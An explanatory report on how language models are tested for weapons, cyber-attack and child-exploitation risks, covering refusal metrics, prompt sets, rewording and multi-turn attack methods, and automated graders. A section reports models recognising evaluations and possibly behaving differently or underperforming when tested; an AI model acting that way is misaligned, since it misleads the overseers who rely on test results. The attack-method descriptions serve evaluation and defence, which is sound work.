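# Automated and manual evaluation of language models for weapons, cyber-attack and child-exploitation risks

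## The three risk areas and what an evaluation measures

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and writes new text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Developers, government institutes and private testing firms test these models for dangerous behaviour before release. They test most heavily for three dangers: help with weapons that can kill many people, help with cyber-attacks, and content that sexualises or endangers children.

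In an automated evaluation, software runs the prompts, and software or another model grades the answers without a person reading each one. In a manual evaluation, people write the prompts as they go, grade the answers, or carry out a task with the model's help. Most published results combine the two, often within a single number.

### Weapons, cyber-attack and child exploitation

The weapons area covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. The worry is that a model could provide knowledge or troubleshooting that a would-be attacker lacks. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 narrows this area to chemistry and biology. Its outcomes of concern range from people with modest skill obtaining a low- or medium-impact weapon to well-resourced groups developing a new biological agent.

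Cyber-attack means help with breaking into computer systems or defrauding their users. Meta divides it into intrusions that a model carries out entirely by itself, the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in real software, and fraud or extortion at scale. Developers often report a score for insecure code in the same chapter, but that score measures a different problem, since a coding assistant can write insecure code for a user who means no harm.

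Child exploitation covers text or images that sexualise a child, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and advice that would help someone groom or abuse a child. It concerns children as victims. What a chatbot may say to users under 18 is a separate matter, which Meta covers in its youth policy.

The grouping goes back at least to 18 April 2024, when Meta released Llama 3 with a model card, a short document describing the model and its testing. The card lists only these three areas under "Critical risks", and the testing methods already differed between them. For weapons, outside experts compared the model's help with what a person can find by web search. For cyber-attack, Meta ran an automated test suite, CyberSecEval. For child safety, a team of experts did red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, and Meta used their sessions to expand its benchmarks,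 the standard sets of test prompts. The card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* kept the three areas in July 2024, and so did the Llama 4 card, in the copy that ConductAtlas holds.

By 2026 Meta had separated child safety from the other two risk areas. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) places chemical, biological and cyber risks in a framework for the most severe dangers, along with loss of human control over AI, and leaves child safety under the company's long-standing content policies. As a result, outsiders can learn less about child safety. The April report on Muse Spark has dozens of figures on weapons and cyber-attack. For content safety, including child safety, Meta describes the method and states that the product met internal thresholds, but publishes no rates.

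### Why ordinary testing falls short

Developers also test for milder harms such as defamation and hate speech. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, uses a single list of fourteen hazards that includes child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons as well as defamation and intellectual property. A single list may suit a filter, but averaging a model's results across it would hide failures in the most serious categories. If a model broke the policy on 10% of weapons prompts and on no others, its average violation rate across fourteen equally weighted categories would be 0.7%.

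Even within the right category, a low failure rate can mislead, because one failure may be enough to cause harm and a determined person can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% success rate, the chance is about 3% for three attempts and 63% for a hundred.

Evaluators also have few real outcomes to check their scores against. Mass-casualty attacks with chemical or biological agents are very rare, and nobody can stage one as an experiment. Cyber-attacks and child abuse are common, but a developer seldom learns what a person did with a particular answer. So evaluators use exam questions, practice targets and simulated requests instead.

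Much of the knowledge involved has lawful uses. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same laboratory technique, and a company's security staff use many of an intruder's tools. A model that refused every request near these subjects would be little help to the people who defend against these threats, so a test has to count both harmful answers and refusals of legitimate requests. Teachers, social workers and content moderators also have good reasons to ask how grooming works, but sexual content about a child is never acceptable.

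### What the model could do, what it answers, what gets through

The question "Is the model safe?" combines three questions with different answers. A capability evaluation measures what the model could do if it did not refuse. A test of behaviour measures what it will answer after refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. A test of the deployed system measures what reaches users when the model runs with filters, standing instructions and monitoring.

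The configurations in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) match these questions closely. "Helpful" is a helpful-only model, meaning it has no refusal training. "Muse Spark 1.1" has refusal training but no outside filters. "System" is the model with the safeguards Meta applies in its own products and in the API it sells to other developers.

| Configuration | Question | Cyber-attack | Chemistry and biology |
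|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | What could it do? | Reproduced 59.0% of 1,507 known software flaws in one try | Scored 52.0% on a test of virology troubleshooting |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | What will it answer? | 11.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded | No refusal result |
| System | What gets through? | 6.9% of the same attacks succeeded | Refused 97.7% of English prompts on hazardous biology |

The first cyber figure comes from a different test than the other two, so only the last two can be compared directly. In that test, the filters stopped 38% of the attacks that got past refusal training. On RedCode, a test of harmful programming, the success rate of multi-turn attacks was 12.0% both with and without the filters. Meta ran the chemistry and biology refusal tests only on the deployed system, so the results don't show how much of the 97.7% comes from the model and how much from the filters.

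Filters also increase false refusals. On legitimate cybersecurity tasks in which the model acts through software tools, the false refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 9.0% when Meta added them. The effect was larger for the earlier Muse Spark, where the false refusal rate on harmless cyber questions was 11.0% for the bare model and 17.6% or 30.3% for the deployed chatbot, depending on its mode.

A capability test needs the helpful-only version of a model because a refusal leaves the capability unmeasured. Meta left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 out of its biology comparisons because the model refused too often for a score to be meaningful. Outside evaluators who can access only the public product will often have the same problem. Readers also have to check which version a score belongs to. In the July report's chapter on cyber capability, "Muse Spark 1.1" without a qualifier means the helpful-only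 version, but a few pages later it means the version with refusal training.

### From policy to decision

Every evaluation of this kind has six steps: setting a policy, prompting the model, collecting its answers, grading each answer, combining the grades into a rate, and using the rate to inform a decision. Each step can be automated or manual, and a single evaluation can mix the two.

People write the policy, which defines what a model must not provide and what counts as an acceptable partial answer. In a capability evaluation, a threat scenario serves the same purpose. Software can help apply the policy. For example, Meta used an AI-assisted human review to check AgentHarm, a public set of malicious tasks for models that use software tools. It removed the tasks that did not break its rules and kept 108.

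Prompts can come from experts, older test sets, or another model. Evaluators can also send the same set unchanged or have a model reword it. Meta first sent 254 severe cyber-misuse requests unchanged to several models, and nearly all the requests failed to get a forbidden answer. In a second run, an attacking model reworded each request, using the replies it received, until it succeeded or ran out of tries. Every model tested this way gave forbidden answers at least some of the time.

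A person chooses the conditions under which a model is tested, and those conditions can affect its score. On Cybench, a set of forty hacking puzzles, Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 solved 35.4% with the smallest allowance of text per attempt and 92.9% with the largest. In an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not, evaluators grade the people's work rather than the model's text.

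Evaluators have the most choice in how they grade answers. A program can check a fact about the world, an LLM judge (a language model with grading instructions) can read the answer, or an expert can score it against a rubric, a written list of points. Meta used two of these methods in RedCode. Software inspected the state of the test computer when the task was to run harmful commands, and an LLM judge read the code when the task was to write harmful code. The choice of grader can change a result substantially. In April, Meta reported that 44.6% of attacks on the first Muse Spark succeeded in a general test of forbidden requests. In July, it reported 25.2% for the same model on the same test, after revising its judge to flag fewer harmless answers.

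People decide what counts toward the failure rate that software calculates. For one set of requests to abuse a code-running tool, the possible verdicts are roughly harmless, potentially malicious and extremely malicious, and Meta counted only the last as a failure. Meta was stricter with the 254 severe requests. The model answered each one three times, and a single bad answer counted as a success for the attacker.

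If a model scores high enough on Cybench, Meta must run harder and more realistic tests, but the decision to release it is a human judgement. According to Meta, the key decision-makers for the first Muse Spark were its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

A benchmark that runs unattended may still depend on questions and a rubric written by experts, and on a judge whose grades people have compared with their own.

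### Violation rate, refusal rate and false refusal

The violation rate is the share of a model's answers that a grader judges to break the policy. Many evaluators report an attack success rate, which is usually a violation rate under attack. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. A false refusal occurs when the model declines a request that the policy allows.

Suppose a test has 300 prompts, and the policy forbids a helpful answer to 200 of them and allows one to the other 100. The model refuses 190 of the forbidden requests and 8 of the allowed ones. Its refusal rate on forbidden requests is 190/200, or 95%, and its false refusal rate is 8/100, or 8%. A grader then reads all 200 replies to the forbidden requests. Four of the ten answers break the policy, and the other six are harmless because they are confused or only give a safety warning. Three of the 190 refusals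 also break the policy, because they begin with an apology but then supply forbidden detail. The violation rate is therefore 7/200, or 3.5%.

Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would have given 5%. Another model might also refuse 190 requests, but break the policy in all ten of its answers and include forbidden detail in six of its refusals. Its refusal rate would again be 95%, but its violation rate would be 8%.

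Part of the problem is how graders recognise a refusal. Meta records a false refusal when the model uses an explicit phrase such as "I cannot help with that", even if a useful suggestion follows. A reply that politely steers the user elsewhere without such a phrase doesn't count as a refusal, but it may not be a violation either. On AgentHarm, Meta added a second LLM judge to identify such replies so that they would not count as harm.

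A model can also answer a dangerous request without giving useful help. For the first Muse Spark, specialists wrote tasks based on the practical obstacles that stop real attackers, each with a scoring rubric. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points. The helpful-only Muse Spark reached that threshold on 10 of 15 chemical tasks. One open-weight comparison model refused none of the 15, so it would have ranked among the most dangerous models in the group on a test that measured only refusals, but it didn't reach the threshold on any task.

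A low refusal rate may also reflect a different policy rather than a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused about 75% of the prompts in BioTIER, a set on hazardous biology, but only 8.6% of a set of virology troubleshooting questions that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had marked for refusal. The deployed Muse Spark refused 98.0% and 86.7% respectively. OpenAI may have chosen a different threshold for refusal, but the percentages alone cannot settle that. High rates also need caution because they cover only the topics in the test. Meta warns that non-experts do not always recognise which agents and procedures are dangerous, and that a prompt set with gaps can create unwarranted confidence.

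## Where the test prompts come from

Refusal and violation rates depend on which requests are in the test. Evaluators get these requests in four ways: experts write them, software rewords existing ones, other models write them, or developers take them from real conversations. Large evaluations usually combine several of these methods because each misses different kinds of requests.

### Prompts written by experts

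Experts can write test prompts about dangers that no user has asked about yet. This matters most for weapons, because real requests are rare and, as Meta warned, non-experts may not know which topics are dangerous. SecureBio's BioTIER, a set of test prompts on hazardous biology, is an example of how specialists try to cover such a field.

The version that Meta used in April has 501 prompts in three categories. "Select Agents" covers individual pathogens and toxins that US agencies regulate, including those that harm animals and crops. "Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern" covers research techniques that could also help someone enhance, produce or spread a dangerous pathogen. "Catastrophe Avoidance" covers technical knowledge that could directly enable a pandemic-capable or other high-impact agent. Prompts based only on a list of notorious pathogens would miss the techniques that apply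 to many organisms.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes how a newer version, with 542 prompts, was built. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when a member of the public asks. Of these, 249 are about catastrophe and 149 are about dual-use research. The model should answer the other 144, which include general questions about virology, biosafety and bioweapons that are close to what it should refuse. "Select Agents" is now a tag that can apply to any of the 398.

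The team first divided each category into themes, and each theme into specific methods or areas of knowledge. Fifteen specialists with doctorates then wrote the prompts by hand, and a prompt entered the set only after three rounds of review and agreement among the reviewers. Next, the team looked for themes, organisms and styles of question with too few prompts and wrote more. Language models helped by scoring every prompt for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill it implied. The writers also varied length and tone, and left the pathogen's name out of some prompts, so that a model couldn't pass by reacting to alarming words.

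A less thorough set of prompts could have missed one theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous. Most of the 52 models they tested answered every prompt in it, and it accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model, failed to refuse 3.6% of the dangerous prompts. Without that theme, the figure would have been about 2%.

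Experts can still share a blind spot, and there is no complete list of dangerous topics to check their work against. Meta reports that outside consultants review the coverage of its refusal tests and find it broadly appropriate, but this is a professional opinion rather than a measurement. BioTIER is also limited to single-message questions in English, with no follow-up or attempt to get around a refusal. Its harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, because many of them ask about risky subjects in general terms. A model could therefore tell some harmless prompts from dangerous ones by style alone.

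The number of prompts per topic also affects the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives every prompt equal weight within BioTIER's dangerous half, so the catastrophe prompts carry 63% of the weight in the combined refusal rate. That share depends on how many prompts the experts wrote, not on how often people ask such questions or how much harm an answer would do.

### Templates, translation and rewording

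Rewording turns a small set of expert-written prompts into a much larger one with little extra work. The simplest method is to have software add the same fixed text, called a template, to every prompt. Meta applied five well-known attack templates to BioTIER and to its own set of chemical weapons prompts. Before Meta releases a product, the product must refuse or answer safely in most cases under each template.

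Adding attack templates to the prompts is a weaker test than it sounds. GPT-5.4 refused 74.7% of the plain BioTIER prompts, but between 76.0% and 92.3% with the templates added. This is probably because developers have trained their models on these attacks, so a familiar template makes a dangerous request easier to spot. Meta plans to add attacks that change in response to the model's answers.

Translating test prompts shows whether a safeguard works outside English. Meta translated both sets into the languages most common on its services and published one average for each set. For BioTIER, the average refusal rate across languages was 97.8%, almost the same as in English. The average doesn't show whether the rate was much lower in any one language. For example, refusal rates of 80% in one language and 99.8% in each of nine others would also average 97.8%.

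Even a change of wording that keeps the meaning can alter a model's answer. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured how much a test misses when it asks each question in only one way. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks: 100 each on physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud, and 70 on violent wrongdoing. Each request had five versions:

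- the original English
- a paraphrase, made by translating it into another language and back
- a Chinese translation
- a mixture of English and Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

Five models received the same 1,850 prompts. An LLM judge marked whether each answer gave usable harmful help.

No version was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons between a new version and the original showed a statistically significant difference, and only one of those, GPT-4o mini in Chinese, was an increase in harmful answers. But different requests got harmful answers in different versions, so many more requests got a harmful answer in at least one version than in the original.

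| Model | Failed in the original wording | Failed in the worst single version | Failed in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the clearest case, gave harmful help on 55 of the 370 original requests. Reworded versions drew harmful answers to another 48 requests that it had handled safely in the original wording, bringing the total to 103 requests that failed in at least one wording. An evaluator who looked only at averages would have concluded that rewording made the model safer, because every reworded version had a lower failure rate than the original.

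Five tries give a model more chances to fail than one, so part of this increase could come from repetition. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, with the randomness setting at zero. None of the 370 requests produced a new failure in either model, so the change in wording caused the extra failures in those two models. They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the increase was largest.

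On average, testing a single version caught 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing three caught 85%. These percentages cover only the five versions in the study, and a sixth could reveal more failures. Three of the four rewordings also relied on the same translation software. The models are now old, the languages were English and Chinese, and the requests did not include child exploitation. Still, a benchmark score based on one wording probably underestimates how many forbidden requests a model will answer in some form.

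The problem affects harmless requests too. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 safe prompts, the models switched from answering to refusing on between 6% and 18% of them. A test that uses only one wording can therefore understate false refusals.

Reworded requests need to be checked to make sure they still ask for the same thing, because a softened request can make a model look safer than it is. In this study, the LLM judge found that the paraphrase and the two versions with Chinese kept the original intent in 92–94% of cases. The indirect questions kept it in only 82%, which partly explains why they drew fewer harmful answers.

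### Models as users and attackers

Another model can write new prompts and continue a conversation after the first reply, so the test can cover gradual escalation, which a fixed list of questions cannot. In Meta's general test of forbidden requests, the first Muse Spark resisted single-message attacks about as well as GPT-5.4. When an attacking model could send further messages, its success rate was seven percentage points higher against Muse Spark than against GPT-5.4.

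The result depends on how good the attacker is. A model with weak knowledge of chemistry will not produce the questions a chemist would ask, and a model with safety training may refuse the job or distort the requests. Zhou and colleagues therefore avoided safety-trained models for most of their rewording. They used translation software and a rule-based program for three versions. They used DeepSeek-V3 for the indirect questions, with instructions meant to prevent refusals.

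The indirect questions also lost their original intent most often. This is more likely in a long conversation, because the attacker can drift to an easier subject and get a harmless answer. A grader comparing that answer with the original request will count it as safe, although the model was never asked the dangerous question, while one looking only at the latest message may count it as a successful attack. Evaluators therefore have to check the conversation as well as the final answer.

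A model attacker can run thousands of conversations, but these do not show what real users do. A low success rate may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the attacker failed to find the prompts that would get past them. Evaluators need a stronger attacker or a human one to tell which is true.

### Prompts from real traffic

Real conversations contain slang, spelling mistakes and misunderstandings that few test writers would invent. OpenAI uses such conversations for its "Production Benchmarks". According to the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI built the set around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. Error rates on this set are therefore higher than in ordinary use.

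OpenAI runs a separate test to estimate what happens in ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, it estimated the rate of forbidden content on a sample that resembles normal traffic, after removing details that identify users. This sample gives a better idea of how often users encounter failures than the hard cases, which help developers find and fix them.

Representative traffic is a poor way to test for very rare dangers. If one conversation in a million includes a request for help with a chemical weapon, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain no such request about 90% of the time. Past traffic also can't show what people will ask once a new model can do more. Developers have more examples to work with for cyber-attacks and child exploitation, but the people who hide their purpose most carefully are the hardest to find in the data.

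Real prompts, like invented ones, need checking against the policy. One of OpenAI's scores for hate speech, 0.868, looked low because the model was marked down for translating text with forbidden content, which OpenAI's policy allows. OpenAI found the error when it investigated the score, whereas BioTIER's reviewers had to agree on how a model should respond before a prompt entered the set.

### Saturation and holdout sets

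As models improve, a test set can become saturated, meaning that nearly every model scores close to 100% and the scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests was saturated by the release of GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI wrote that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing its results in favour of the Production Benchmarks.

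Small prompt sets make it hard to compare models that refuse almost every request. In Meta's April test of severe cyber-misuse requests, GPT-5.4 refused 99.0% and the deployed Muse Spark 99.6%. At those rates, GPT-5.4 would answer five of 500 prompts and Muse Spark two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need roughly 3,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Adding more plain requests might not be worthwhile, however. When Meta tested cyber misuse with attacks, 59.0% succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 9.0% against Muse Spark without its outside filters, a much larger difference than the plain requests had shown.

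Capability tests can level off below 100%. Muse Spark scored 89.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.1% on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge. The gap was much wider on Cybench, where models have to use that knowledge to solve puzzles. Muse Spark solved 65.4% and Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%, although Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 puzzles.

Harder prompts reveal some of the differences between models that easier prompts hide, though not in every category. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, the four models compared scored between 0.916 and 0.966 for sexual content involving minors, where 1 means no forbidden answers. For extremism, three of the four scored 1.000. Most of the declines from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 were not statistically significant, so a harder prompt set may also need to be larger.

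Choosing prompts by difficulty also biases the results. If a developer collects requests that its current model got wrong, that model will do badly on them by design. The next model will probably score better even if it is no safer overall, because some of the earlier failures happened by chance and won't recur. For the same reason, a set built from one company's failures doesn't allow a fair comparison with other companies' models. Such a set works best for tracking later models, as long as the prompts stay the same.

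A model can also score well because its training data included the test. Meta saw signs of this on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning solutions. For a refusal test, a developer might train a model to refuse the exact prompts in the set without making it more careful with similar ones. BioTIER shares its prompts only on request and keeps a holdout set, which developers don't receive. If a model refuses far more of the shared prompts than of the holdout prompts, it has probably learned the test. A holdout set can't reveal a topic that its writers overlooked, because the same people wrote both sets of prompts.

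### When a model recognises the test

A model may also recognise from artificial prompts that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. It might refuse a dangerous request that it would answer for a real user, or deliberately do badly on a capability test. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

Apollo Research, an outside testing company, found a higher rate of evaluation awareness in the first Muse Spark than in any model it had previously tested. Meta then examined 20 evaluations and found evidence that awareness had affected behaviour in three. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or informed the decision to launch. Most of the affected tests came from outside Meta and used public materials, which may have been in the model's training data. In Meta's own tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never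 wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

This is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

Newer models seem to think more often about whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published results from its pre-release testing of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. These results come from alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as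 its developers intend, so they do not show how often a model recognises a question about weapons or child abuse as a test.

The 96% also doesn't measure how often the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic comes closer to measuring this in its own audits, which check inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

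*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised or lowered its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the score in the opposite direction. A model's guess about what the evaluator wants may therefore matter more than its awareness of being tested.

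Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that simulates the setting a model would really work in. A long simulated job, with invented colleagues and files, is harder to make realistic than a single question. A one-line request for a dangerous procedure looks much the same whether an evaluator or an attacker sends it, unless the model has seen that exact line in a published benchmark.

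## How automated graders score answers, and how often they err

After a model answers a test prompt, a grader decides whether the answer violates the policy. An automated grader can pass a violation or flag an acceptable answer. Its sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Both depend on how much of the answer's meaning the grader takes into account, which ranges from very little for a program that looks for the word "sorry" to much more for a language model with a specialist's checklist.

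### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest grader searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot help" and outputs "refused" or "answered". It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same text. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, a test of requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, call the method brittle because it counts replies that apologise and then help anyway as refusals.

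Keyword matching also makes the opposite mistake, counting a safe answer as a failure when the model avoids helping without using a stock phrase. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of safety questions in Chinese, applied a keyword rule to answers from Qwen3.5-397B that were already labelled "safe". The rule found a refusal in 77.7% of those on sexual and vulgar content and 70.7% of those on violence and terrorism. A grader that relied on keywords would have counted the other 22–29% as failures.

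### Trained safety classifiers

A safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, is a model that developers train on labelled examples. It takes the request, the answer or both, and outputs a label, sometimes with a hazard category. *RAS* (2026), a study of how to measure refusal, uses a smaller classifier that takes each request with its answer and outputs 1 if the answer directly helps with the harmful request and 0 if it doesn't.

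Developers of classifiers tend to report low error rates. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones across seven public test sets. It reads only prompts, so it can filter them but can't grade answers. Astroware AI then examined the remaining failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were labeling mistakes in the test sets. That may well be right, but checking only the failures can only improve a score. Some verdicts counted as correct may also have matched a wrong label.

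Classifiers typically err on text unlike their training examples. An attack can produce such text by pushing a model into garbled or oddly styled answers, and each model also has its own way of writing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models. On average the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip. The test was harder than ordinary grading because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. But a reported attack success rate is made up of flagged answers, so errors on them matter more than correct grades on plain refusals.

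Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a real success. If a grader with a specificity of 99.9% checks 1,000 harmless answers to the same forbidden request, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it flags at least one, which would lead the evaluator to record a successful attack that never happened.

A classifier also reflects the policy of whoever labelled its training data. In one case from *Who Judges the Judges?*, a model faithfully translated a harmful text. The classifier YuFeng-XGuard passed the translation as safe, and another, MD-Judge, flagged it. The benchmark labelled the translation "unsafe", so YuFeng-XGuard was counted as wrong. OpenAI's policy allows translation of hateful text, so under that policy a flag on such an answer could be the mistake. A developer whose policy differs from the classifier's usually has to retrain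 it or choose another.

### LLM judges with a general policy

An LLM judge takes a policy, a request and an answer, and outputs a verdict, often with a reason. An evaluator can change the policy by editing the judge's instructions. For example, in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the verdict is "yes" if the answer gives harmful, actionable help, and "no" if it refuses, redirects the user or stays too vague. The instructions don't define "too vague", and on a question about a chemical weapon, it might take a specialist to know whether the missing detail matters.

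Errors typically come from unclear thresholds, which can make a grader too lenient or too strict. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared several LLM judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar missed about 14 violations for every acceptable answer it flagged with one set of instructions, 20 with another, and about 5 when the instructions included worked examples. Another judge flagged too much. Evaluators therefore can't assume that LLM judges are lenient and adjust every score upwards.

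In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the same 600 answers to eight automated graders: a phrase matcher, five LLM judges and two trained classifiers. Half the answers were labelled harmful and half were refusals, so most should have been easy to grade. All eight graders agreed on only 55.5% of the answers. Agreement between pairs ranged from 59.9% (the phrase matcher and an LLM judge with strict instructions) to 94.2% (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini). The graders also disagreed about which of the four tested models was the safest.

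Some of the variation in scores comes from the grader itself. Zhou, Ye and colleagues had most of the graders score the answers three times with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 0.5% of the answers and DeepSeek on 4.8%. If DeepSeek were the only grader, a difference of one or two percentage points between two models' scores could be noise.

Graders need a separate rule for incoherent answers. Under a general policy, these answers usually pass as safe because they contain nothing useful, so a weak model can look safe in a language it handles poorly. The grading guide in *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, scores language quality separately and doesn't count an answer as evidence of safe behaviour if it avoided harm only by making no sense.

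### A rubric for each question

For each FORTRESS prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes/no questions about the answer, such as whether it names specific materials or gives instructions for a particular attack. The judge answers these questions, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as harmful in general. Scale AI, which created the test, has more than 1,010 such prompts and has published 500 of them.

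Three LLM judges (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read each answer and reply "yes" or "no" to every question in its rubric. The answer's harm score is the percentage of questions to which most judges reply "yes". A model's average risk score is its mean harm score over all prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average risk score, at 14.1, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 78.1.

Models with the same average risk score can have very different violation rates. A model could score 14 by answering 14% of the prompts in full and refusing the rest, or by revealing about one item in seven on every prompt. The score also gives every rubric question the same weight. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), which extends the test to Korean, weights each question from 1 to 3 by the severity of the information. If a rubric has five questions of weight 1 and one of weight 3, an answer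 that reveals only the most dangerous item scores 37.5%, compared with 16.7% with equal weights.

Rubrics typically err by omission, because a judge that follows the list will pass an answer that is dangerous in a way the experts didn't foresee. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their writers for FORTRESS were experts in attacking models but lacked the deep specialist knowledge of real malicious actors. A rubric can also include too much. Lee and colleagues rewrote the FORTRESS rubrics to remove points that counted a missing disclaimer or safety warning as harm. FORTRESS leaves out offensive cyber operations, partly because Knight and colleagues found no objective threshold of risk that a judge could apply.

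The panel flagged 93.9% of the items that people had labeled "harmful" (its sensitivity), and 92.0% of its "harmful" verdicts matched the human labels (its precision). Overall agreement was 89.1%. If these three figures describe the same verdicts, about 77% of the human labels must have been "harmful", and the panel's specificity must have been about 73%, which means that it flagged more than a quarter of the items that people considered acceptable.

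The high precision therefore depends on a sample in which most items were harmful, and it can't be assumed to hold for a model that seldom breaks the policy. If 50 of 1,000 verdicts should be "harmful" and the error rates stay the same, the panel would correctly flag 47 and wrongly flag about 260, for a precision of 15%. Its precision would probably be higher in practice, because most answers from a cautious model are plain refusals, which are easy to grade as harmless.

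### RAND's autograder for biology protocols

Rubrics can also measure capability. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for common techniques that someone could also use to make stand-ins for biological threats. Biologists wrote the rubrics, and an LLM judge, which RAND calls an autograder, scored the protocols of 11 models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest.

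In preliminary checks, the autograder performed on a par with human experts who used the same rubrics. Persaud and colleagues say they need to study its accuracy more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions. They also mention unsolved problems in rubric design, including clarity and how to score the order of steps. The problem of scoring order is serious because a protocol can contain every required step and still fail if two of them are in the wrong order.

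Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, reused 48 of these biology items. Three biologists with doctorates had scored each answer against a list of one to 22 points. The best autograder did about as well as three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology, and used less than a thousandth of the time and money. That performance is useful for routine grading, but it is a low standard for judgements about weapons. All 48 answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, so the result is weak evidence about how well autograders would score long, plausible protocols from a current one. Because the sample is small, an autograder that matched the experts on 43 of 48 items could have a true match rate anywhere from about 78% to 95%.

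The simplest method, giving the judge the whole rubric in one prompt and asking for one score, worked best across the study's four tests, which also included forbidden requests and school essays. Having another model rewrite the rubric or split it into smaller criteria usually made the scores less accurate. This isn't evidence against the separate questions in FORTRESS, because experts wrote them. It suggests that detailed rubrics help because of the specialist's knowledge in them, and that a model can't supply that knowledge by dividing a general instruction into parts.

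### When violations are rare

Most validation studies report how often a judge agrees with a human. That number is hard to interpret when nearly every answer is acceptable. Suppose a human and a judge each grade 1,000 answers:

| | Judge: violation | Judge: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: violation | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Human: acceptable | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

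The judge and the human agree on 980 of the 1,000 answers, or 98%, but the judge misses half of the violations. A program that passed every answer would also agree with the human 98% of the time.

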